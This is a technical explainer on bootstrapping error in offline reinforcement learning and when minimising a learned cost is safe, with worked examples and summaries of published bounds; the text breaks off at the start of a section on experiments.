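# Bootstrapping error in offline value learning, and when a learned cost can safely be minimised

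## Learning values from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from a numerical signal of how well they turn out. Most of its methods work by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a better way of acting using only a fixed record of earlier decisions, such as the treatment histories of hospital patients. This is most appealing where experiments on the real system are dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example, since no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients just so it could learn from the results.

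An agent learning from a fixed dataset can only improve on the recorded behaviour by sometimes acting differently, and the dataset does not show what happens when it does. The agent has to estimate the outcome. Many methods build these estimates from other estimates, so one mistake can spread to the rest. Mistakes that spread this way are called bootstrapping error.

### States, actions and values

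At each step the agent observes a state $s$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action $a$. The environment then produces a reward $r$, which is a single number, and a next state $s'$. The usual model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

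The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. As a rule of thumb, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ corresponds to looking about $T$ steps ahead, so 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

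The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. An agent with the exact action values of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state, but in practice it has to learn these values.

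### The Bellman backup

A return is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next step onwards. The values therefore satisfy an equation that links each state to its successors:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

A Bellman backup turns this equation into an update by computing the right-hand side from the current estimates and assigning the result to the left-hand side. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the update uses an average over the actions that $\pi$ would take in $s'$ instead of the maximum.

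Murphy works through a small example. Three squares, S1 to S3, stand in a column with an exit at each end, and the agent can move up or down. Leaving through the bottom exit, below S3, pays a reward of 1 and every other move pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. When the agent first steps down from S3 it receives the reward, and the estimate for "down from S3" becomes 1. In the next episode it steps down from S2 into S3. That move pays nothing, but the best estimate at S3 is now 1, so the backup gives

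$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

One episode later, the estimate for "down from S1" becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. All three estimates are correct, and the agent found two of them without following a move through to the reward.

With a known model and a table with one entry per state-action pair, each full round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so errors in the starting values shrink toward zero. But this guarantee requires updating every entry, and a fixed dataset may not contain every pair.

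### Temporal-difference training and the actor-critic loop

Most agents have no model of the environment and see only sampled transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate part of the way towards a target that it computes from one such transition:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here $y$ is the target and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. With $\eta = 0.1$, the S2 estimate in Murphy's example would move from 0 to 0.09 at the first update and rise toward 0.9 over many repetitions. Computing the target for one estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping, which is unrelated to statistical resampling. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, uses the return that followed, once the trajectory is complete. This avoids bootstrapping but gives much noisier estimates.

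Realistic problems have too many states to store the values in a table, so a neural network approximates them. Training resembles ordinary regression. For each transition in a batch, the network is adjusted to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to the target. But the targets come from the network itself, so they shift whenever its parameters do. The standard fix is a target network, a second copy that supplies the targets and changes only slowly, either through a periodic refresh or as a moving average of the main network's parameters. This makes training steadier but adds no information about the actual outcomes of actions.

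Continuous actions bring a further problem. A robot with six joints can apply any combination of six torques, and searching all of them for the maximum at every update is impractical. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the value network, the critic, rates highly. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the stored data.
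2. Let the actor propose an action $a'$ in each next state $s'$, and compute the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ with the target network.
3. Adjust the critic so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards the target.
4. Let the actor propose its own action in each stored state $s$, and adjust the actor so that the critic's value for that action goes up.

The loop uses stored actions only in step 3. In steps 2 and 4, the critic evaluates the actor's actions, whether or not the data contain similar ones. Widely used versions of this loop include DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient); its successor TD3, which keeps two critics and builds the target from the lower of their values; and SAC (soft actor-critic), whose policy stays partly random.

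TD3 uses a second critic because the maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. Murphy illustrates this with a state that has many actions whose rewards scatter around −0.1. Some actions look good by luck and taking the maximum selects them, so the agent may enter that state when it could have received a guaranteed reward of 0 elsewhere.

### What changes without new data

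An online agent corrects such mistakes by trying the actions it overrates. In Murphy's column, for example, all estimates might be correct except the one for "up from S3", which is 5 when the true value is 0.81. The next backup at S2 uses the larger of the two S3 estimates and gives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ instead of 0.9. But when the agent then goes up from S3, it lands in S2 with no reward, and (at a learning rate of 1) the estimate of 5 falls to 4.05. After the next attempt it is 3.28. After eight attempts it is below 1, the value of going down, and the agent stops choosing to go up.

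Now suppose the agent has only a dataset in which nobody went up from S3. The 5 stays unchanged, and every backup at S2 copies it. According to Levine and colleagues, the central difficulty of the offline setting is that the policy cannot try the actions it overrates, and the errors can build up over repeated updates. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason, that the agent gets no new state-action pairs or rewards to correct the estimate.

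The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the dataset. It is often unknown, and often a mixture of several policies. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) call actions out-of-distribution when they lie far outside the critic's training data. A critic network still outputs a value for such an action, but it extrapolates that value from its fit to other actions. States don't cause this problem during training, because every $s$ and $s'$ comes from the dataset. They do cause it when the trained policy runs in the world and reaches states that the dataset doesn't cover.

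Ordinary methods can still work offline. Levine and colleagues point to QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. For more limited data, *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) summarises the usual remedies as keeping the policy near actions that the data support or making the critic pessimistic about other actions.

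### Copying the data instead

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by not learning values. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state, so it has no bootstrapped targets and no critic for the policy to exploit. According to *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cloned policy often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, which matters whenever the people or programs that produced the data were not experts.

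Cloning also accumulates errors, because a small slip can take the policy into a state that the data do not cover, where it is likely to slip again. Levine and colleagues restate a 2011 result that, in the worst case, a clone's expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$ if it errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the states in the data. Training on states that the policy itself visits, with correct labels for them, reduces this growth to $H\epsilon$. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, leaving aside a constant in both bounds, the first is about 100 mistakes, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps, and the second is about one. Still, a method that learns values has to outperform cloning to justify its extra risk.

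### Costs and limits

In many tasks, the designer wants to keep a second quantity low, such as collisions or energy use. A cost $c(s,a)$ records this quantity at each step, separately from the reward. The cost value function $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of future costs after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. It obeys the same kind of Bellman equation as before, with $c$ in place of $r$, and a cost critic learns it by the same bootstrapping. In some studies, the agent must also infer the per-step cost from examples such as labelled bad trajectories.

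Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected discounted cost. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

where $b$ is the cost budget. The offline formulation in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) adds one more condition, a cap on how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy.

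A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, in effect a price per unit of cost, folds the budget into a single objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_c(\pi) - b \right)$$

If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, a larger $\lambda$ makes the objective worse, so the policy has to lower its cost. If its cost is below the limit, the minimising $\lambda$ is zero and only reward counts. Solving for $\lambda$ and the policy together gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem when at least one available policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this condition for a version that also allows random mixtures of policies.

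Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use a maze that makes the trade-off easy to see. Reaching the goal pays 1, each step loses 0.01, each step inside a marked cell costs 1, and the cost budget is 5. Suppose a shortcut crosses eight marked cells and the safe detour takes 30 steps longer. Leaving discounting aside, the detour gives up 0.30 of reward to save 8 units of cost, so it becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.30/8 = 0.0375$. The agent finds such a price by adjusting it after each episode:

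$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\text{ep}} - b)\right)$$

where $C_{\text{ep}}$ is the cost of the episode and $\alpha$ a step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

That method is online and measures $C_{\text{ep}}$ by running the policy. An offline learner cannot do this during training, so it has to use an estimate, often from the same cost critic that guides its choice of actions. An error in the critic can then affect both the choice of action and the check on that choice. If the critic estimates the shortcut's cost as 1 when the true cost is 8, the policy appears to be under budget, the penalty weight falls towards zero, and the policy takes the shortcut.

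Much of the experimental evidence comes from the MuJoCo control tasks, in which a policy moves a simulated robot forward by applying torques to its joints. The robots include the two-legged Walker2D and the running HalfCheetah. Scores usually follow the scale of *D4RL* (2020), a collection of offline datasets. A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 is that of an expert.

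In an actor-critic method with costs, the actor is trained to choose actions that make $Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)$ large, where $Q_r$ is the reward critic and $Q_c$ is the cost critic. When the estimates are noisy, this tends to favour actions whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. A falling cost estimate may therefore mean that the policy has become safer, or only that it now chooses actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The question is when raising a learned value, or lowering a learned cost, improves the true quantity.

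## How errors grow through repeated updates: the theory

Bellman backups copy an error at an unrecorded action into the estimates for earlier states, so it does more damage than it would if it stayed at that action. Every round of training also adds new errors. Kumar and colleagues use a short inequality to describe this growth.

### The error recursion

Let $Q_k$ be the critic after training round $k$. In each round the critic fits targets computed from $Q_{k-1}$. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the exact Bellman backup, so that $\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}$ is the result of a perfect fit at every state and action. The analysis tracks two errors:

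$$\delta_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}(s,a)|, \qquad \zeta_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|$$

The Bellman error $\delta_k$ is the mistake that round $k$ adds. The total error $\zeta_k$ is the distance from the true optimal value. An exact backup leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, so adding and subtracting $\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}$ gives

$$Q_k - Q^* = (Q_k - \mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}) + (\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1} - \mathcal{T}Q^*)$$

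The first bracket has size $\delta_k$. In the second, the rewards cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times the difference between two maxima at the next state. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest gap between the two functions at any single action. Therefore

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

(Kumar and colleagues print the maximum outside the expectation. That version is the same when the next state is certain, but with random next states the derivation only supports the form above.)

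The last term covers every action at the next state, including unrecorded ones. A critic can therefore fit all the recorded transitions closely and still have wrong values for them. Kumar and colleagues expect $\delta_k$ itself to be large at unrecorded actions, because training never reduces it there directly.

Now suppose that each round adds an error of at most $d$ everywhere. Leaving aside the error in the starting values, which fades as $\gamma^k$, the total error after $k$ rounds is at most

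$$d\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $9.6d$ after 10 rounds, $63d$ after 100 and $99d$ after 500, with a limit of $100d$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 100. A per-round error of 0.1 can grow to 10, and an error of 1 can grow to 100, the full range of possible values.

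The total gets this large only if the errors have the same sign. For a fixed policy, the error in its estimated value is exactly the discounted sum of the one-step errors along its path, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the errors were independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $d$, their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of only about $7d$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Choosing actions by their estimated values makes the errors share a sign, so their total can approach $100d$.

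### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose a state has ten unrecorded actions with the same true value, and the critic's errors for them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected error is zero for an action named in advance. But the backup uses the largest of the ten estimates, whose error averages about 1.54. The error of the smallest estimate averages about −1.54. The average error of the largest estimate grows slowly with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two actions to 2.51 for a hundred.

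Suppose that every state is like this, that all rewards are zero, and that the ten actions in a state lead to the same next state. All true values are then zero. Each backup discounts the average overestimate $m$ from the round before and adds a new one:

$$m_k = \gamma\, m_{k-1} + 1.54$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the overestimate is about 15 after 10 rounds and 98 after 100, and it approaches 154. If the target used the average of the ten estimates instead of the maximum, the expected error would stay at zero.

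Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse the same effect in a bandit, a problem with a single state and a single decision, where the actions are called arms. If each reward has variance 1, the average reward of an arm tried $N$ times has variance $1/N$, so the typical error is 0.1 after 100 tries and 1 after a single try. The highest average is likely to belong to a rarely tried arm, even if that arm is poor. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the noise in an arm's estimated value also affects whether that arm is chosen.

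Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that this can happen even when the data are nearly perfect. In their example, the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the others give 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose 480 of 500 trials (96%) use the best arm and the remaining 20 each use a different arm. The chance that at least one of those 20 arms gave 1 is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. The learner then picks an arm that did, and its average reward is only 1/4 per trial. More trials of the best arm would not help, because its estimate is already exact.

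The figure of 1.54 assumes that the errors are independent and the true values are equal. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions. If every pair of errors has correlation 0.9, the average error at the maximum falls to about 0.49, which still grows to 49 over many backups. Clear differences in true value also reduce the error. If one action is better than the other nine by five standard deviations of the error, one of the others overtakes it only about once in 500 cases. Selection therefore does the most harm when the actions are nearly equal or the errors are large compared with the true differences, as they easily can be for unrecorded actions.

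In an actor-critic method, the actor is trained to find this maximum. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) both warn that the policy then favours actions with falsely high values.

### The same argument for costs

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. If the reward is defined as $r = -c$, every return changes sign, and so does every value:

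$$\min_a Q_c(s,a) = -\max_a \left(-Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

The recursion and the selection argument therefore apply to a cost critic with the signs reversed. When a policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost from ten whose true costs are equal, that estimate is too low by 1.54 on average, and repeated backups can turn this into an underestimate of 154. These figures match the overestimates for a value critic because the normal distribution is symmetric. With a skewed distribution, the size of the underestimate depends on how often the critic makes large underestimates.

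The symmetry also appears in a formal guarantee for constrained problems. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward critic $f$ and a cost critic $g$ with the losses

$$2\,\mathcal{E}(f) + A(f) \quad \text{for reward}, \qquad 2\,\mathcal{E}(g) - A(g) \quad \text{for cost}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the critic departs from the Bellman equation on the data. The term $A$ is the average difference between the critic's value for the policy's action and its value for the recorded action. Adding $A$ to the loss of a critic that estimates reward lowers its estimates for the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones, and subtracting $A$ from the loss of a critic that estimates cost raises them.

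When the actor maximises $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, the price $\lambda$ determines which errors it selects. Suppose both critics have independent errors of unit variance at ten equally good actions. The chosen action's cost is then underestimated on average by

$$1.54\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

This is 0.15 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 1.09 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.51 for $\lambda = 5$. Raising $\lambda$ because the policy appears to exceed its budget therefore also makes the policy select more strongly for underestimated cost.

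Unlike many rewards, costs are often non-negative, such as one unit per collision. When they are, the true $Q_c$ can't be below zero. If the critic's estimates can't go below zero either, they can underestimate the true cost by at most its full value. For an action with a true long-term cost of 8, the underestimate is at most 8, and the cost of a perfectly safe action can't be underestimated at all.

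This protection exists only if the critic's output respects the floor. An ordinary network with a linear output layer can produce −50 for an unrecorded action even if every recorded cost is positive. A recorded transition with a cost of 1 that leads to this action then gets the target

$$1 + 0.99 \times (-50) = -48.5$$

and the recorded collision disappears from the estimate. With a floor at zero, the target would be at least 1. Jin and colleagues build such limits into their algorithm for rewards, cutting every estimate off at zero and at the largest return still possible. Hong and colleagues only allow critics with values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the per-step cost is itself learned, the floor also requires a cost model that never gives negative costs.

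Even then, the floor limits only the size of the error. If a dangerous action has a true cost of 40 but an estimated cost of 0, and a safe action's true and estimated costs are both 2, the policy still picks the dangerous one.

### Limiting the actions in the backup

One response is to take the maximum only over policies that stay close to the data. Kumar and colleagues analyse a backup restricted to a set of policies $\Pi$. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ rounds, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $\mu$ the distribution of the data, and $\delta(s,a)$ a bound on the Bellman error in every round. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

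$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\!\left[\,|V^{\pi_k}(s) - V^*(s)|\,\right] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\, C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\right] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

(The proof in their appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the first term, which the theorem leaves out.)

The suboptimality constant $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the largest difference, over all states, between a backup of the true values $Q^*$ restricted to $\Pi$ and an unrestricted one. It is zero if $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy, but it can be large if $\Pi$ contains only the behaviour policy and that policy is poor.

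The concentrability coefficient $C(\Pi)$ measures the mismatch between the states that the allowed policies visit and the states in the data. For each number of steps $k$, let $c(k)$ be a number such that no sequence of $k$ allowed policies makes any state more than $c(k)$ times as likely as it is in the data. The coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers:

$$C(\Pi) = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,\gamma^{k-1} c(k)$$

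The weights add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weighted average of $k$ is 199 steps, so the coefficient depends heavily on where the policies end up after hundreds of decisions. The coefficient's smallest value is 1, which Kumar and colleagues give for a set that contains only the policy that generated the data. If an allowed policy can reach a state that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. Actions affect the bound separately, through the maximum of $\delta$ over the allowed policies.

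Enlarging $\Pi$ lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$ but raises $C(\Pi)$ and usually also the worst Bellman error. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $90 \times C(\Pi) \times \delta + 10 \times \alpha(\Pi)$, where $\delta$ is the averaged worst error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10.

| Allowed policies | $C(\Pi)$ | $\delta$ | $\alpha(\Pi)$ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
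| Behaviour policy only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Any mix of common recorded actions | 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| All policies | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 180 |

Kumar and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy travels from the top left to the bottom right with a little random exploration. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from the rarely visited cells to the well-covered ones. Backups that use only the behaviour policy's own actions contain these errors, but give the values of a policy that heads for the wrong corner. A moderate restriction keeps most of the error in the rarely visited cells and loses little of the optimal policy's value.

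The restriction that they recommend depends on which actions the behaviour policy $\beta$ takes often enough. The set $\Pi_\epsilon$ contains every policy that avoids all actions with $\beta(a \mid s) < \epsilon$. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds its concentrability coefficient:

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon) \le C(\beta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}(1-\epsilon)\right)$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the lowest frequency in the data of any state that policies in $\Pi_\epsilon$ can reach. The coefficient is then finite, but the bound on it can be enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a rarest state that makes up 1% of the data, the factor in brackets is about 8,900.

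A support constraint limits which actions a policy may take but not how often it takes them. A distribution constraint also keeps the probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random. Its data contain every action, so even an ordinary actor-critic method can do well. A tight distribution constraint would keep the learned policy nearly random, while a support constraint would let it choose the best action every time.

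A distribution constraint gives some control over the states the policy reaches. If the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the divergence between their state distributions is at most of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Levine and colleagues call this bound very loose in practice. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is of order 100.

The case for support constraints assumes the critic is about equally accurate on all the actions the constraint allows. Kumar and colleagues expect this of a flexible network because it can fit rare examples as well as common ones. But fitting a noisy example closely doesn't make the estimate accurate. In the bandit with 20 rarely tried arms, the average for each arm fits its data perfectly, yet the learner still picks a bad arm. How often an action appears in the data therefore matters as well as whether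 it appears, and pessimistic methods use this information directly.

### What pessimism guarantees

A pessimistic bandit learner subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the arm with the highest result. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms, $N(a)$ counts the trials of arm $a$, and $\delta$ here is a permitted probability of failure. In the example with 500 trials, setting $\delta = 1/500$ gives the best arm a penalty of 0.10 and a score of 0.40. An arm with a single lucky trial gets a penalty of 2.23 and a score of −1.23. The learner now picks the best arm.

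Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with $H$ steps. Let $u_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the estimate at step $h$ exceeds an exact backup of the next step's estimate. For a policy $\hat\pi$ that always takes the highest-valued action, they show that the loss compared with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u_h] - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u_h]$$

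The first sum adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's own path. It is the dangerous one, because the policy chose this path by looking at the estimates. Now suppose that a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is at least as large as the estimation error at every state, action and step. After subtracting it, every $u_h$ lies between $-2\Gamma_h$ and 0. The first sum can then no longer add to the loss, and

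$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The remaining sum includes only the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The data can therefore be poor elsewhere without weakening the guarantee, as long as the penalties there are large enough. If the data miss the optimal path, the penalties along it are large and the guarantee is weak. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove this part of the loss. In the linear models they study, where rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, their method is optimal in the worst case up to factors of $d$ and $H$. If the data cover the optimal path well, the method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded trajectories (ignoring logarithms), so halving the loss takes four times the data.

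The same argument applies to costs with the signs reversed, so the learner adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. If the penalty covers the estimation error everywhere, the estimated long-term cost is never below the true cost of the learned policy. Any policy whose estimate is within budget is therefore within budget, and lowering the estimate lowers an upper bound on the true cost. An unpenalised critic can underestimate the cost, so a policy whose estimate is within budget may still exceed it.

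Rashidinejad and colleagues express the same requirement through single-policy concentrability. Their coefficient $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. It equals 1 for data from an optimal policy. The older requirement applies to every policy, including bad ones. In bandits, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result also holds when the learner is compared with any other arm that the data cover, so it does nearly as well as the best well-covered arm even if the data lack the optimal one.

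Pessimism isn't always optimal. If more than half of the trials in a bandit use the best arm ($C^* < 2$), picking the most frequent arm fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $N$, while the pessimistic learner's guarantee improves only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The most frequent arm can be a bad choice once $C^*$ exceeds 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the pessimistic learner's penalty is optimal both for $C^* < 2$ and for larger $C^*$. When there are at least two separate situations, with one decision in each, pessimism is optimal for every $C^*$ up to logarithmic factors. For tasks with many steps, they prove this only for part of the range of $C^*$ and up to factors of the horizon.

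### When good features and broad coverage are not enough

In the recursion, a per-round error of $d$ adds up to at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. But $d$ may not stay constant, because when a critic extrapolates, its new error can be proportional to the error already in its targets. If each backup multiplies the old error by 1.05 through extrapolation and by 0.99 through discounting, the error grows by about 4% per round and is more than 2,000 times as large after 200 rounds.

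Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that in some problems no algorithm can avoid such growth, even when the value of every policy is an exact linear function of $d$ known features and the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. In ordinary regression, these conditions are enough for accurate predictions from a moderate amount of data. But for a task with $H$ steps, estimating the value of a policy can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

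The example has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data include decisions from the ordinary states but none from the special one. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$, so its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary state. In each ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the next step's special state. To estimate an ordinary state's value, the learner must therefore extrapolate the value of that special state. Each step back towards the start multiplies the error by $\sqrt{d/2}$.

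With $d = 20$ and $H = 10$, the error grows by a total factor of $10^{10/2} = 100{,}000$. A million samples at the last step give a typical error of 0.001, which becomes 100 at the start. The true value at the start is either 0 or 1. To tell these cases apart, the learner would have to detect an average reward of 0.00001 in outcomes of +1 and −1, which takes on the order of ten billion samples.

The data in this example contain no decisions from states that the policy visits. If the data come from a single policy, the same result can't hold for every policy, because the learner can at least evaluate the one that produced the data. Wang and colleagues prove a separate exponential bound for that case under a weaker assumption about the features. They also identify two conditions that avoid the exponential bound. Either the data are close to what the evaluated policy would produce, or the features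 can exactly represent a backup of any linear estimate, which is called completeness.

Broad coverage of the states doesn't solve the problem either. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, construct problems in which no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data, and the learner knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. Even so, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

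In their construction, the agent chooses once between a known payoff and a random move to one of many intermediate states. Only some of these are reachable, and the learner doesn't know which. In one version of the problem, half of the intermediate states are reachable and lead to a reward with probability 1/4. In the other version, a quarter are reachable and the probability is 1/2. The known payoff lies between the two, so the right choice depends on the version. But the data sample all the intermediate states equally, including the unreachable ones, and in both versions the overall frequency of the reward is

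$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$$

The unreachable states lead to other outcomes, whose frequencies are also the same in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the learner has to see individual states repeatedly, which is rare when there are many states. The task would be easy if the data contained only reachable states, so the extra data from unreachable ones do harm. Foster and colleagues prove a related result for data from a mixture of real policies, where the required number of samples grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

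The obstacle disappears when each action has only one possible outcome, and good coverage and a set of candidates that includes the true value function are then enough. Random outcomes require a further assumption, such as completeness. Hong and colleagues instead assume that a set of candidate functions includes the correct ratio of an optimal policy's visits to those in the data. When the per-step costs are known, their method guarantees nearly optimal reward with a cost at most slightly over the limit. Running it with a slightly stricter limit removes the excess.

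But their guarantee needs coverage of every candidate policy, whereas pessimism for rewards alone needs coverage of only one good policy. This is because the algorithm sets the weight on cost by checking whether each policy it tries exceeds the cost limit. A deliberately high cost estimate may put a safe policy over the limit, so the algorithm needs an accurate estimate for every policy it tries.

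### What worst-case results cannot tell a practitioner

These bounds are often too loose to guide the choice of a dataset. For pessimistic learning over many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of order $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ for $S$ states and $N$ samples. With 1,000 states, $C^* = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and values of up to 100, their method needs about 20 trillion samples to guarantee a loss of at most 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound for any method is about one billion samples, and neither figure can be used to predict how a particular network will do on a particular task.

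The lower bounds only show that hard problems exist. A real critic may extrapolate far better than the worst case, as QT-Opt's success with logged grasps suggests. Its error may also exceed the upper bounds, because they hold only under conditions that nobody can check from the dataset alone. Calculating a concentrability coefficient requires knowing where untried policies would go. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the error at every state and action. They give a formula for linear models, but with deep networks researchers often use the disagreement between several critics instead. If all the critics make the same mistake at an unrecorded action, their disagreement is too small to cover the error and the guarantee doesn't apply.

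A bound on the size of an error also doesn't show whether the error changes a decision. If the reward critic is 5 too high for every action, the policy still picks the right one. A cost critic that is 5 too low everywhere also ranks the actions correctly, but it can make a policy with a true cost of 12 appear to meet a budget of 10. A critic that reliably identifies the lower-cost of two actions may therefore still be unfit for checking a budget, which requires accurate cost estimates as well as a correct ranking.

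## Controlled experiments on where the error comes from

The theory shows how large the errors can get, but not which source of error matters most in a real network. The data may lack the actions the policy selects, the targets may pass on errors, or the network may extrapolate badly. Several groups have tried to separate these sources by changing one factor at a time.

### Expert data and random data

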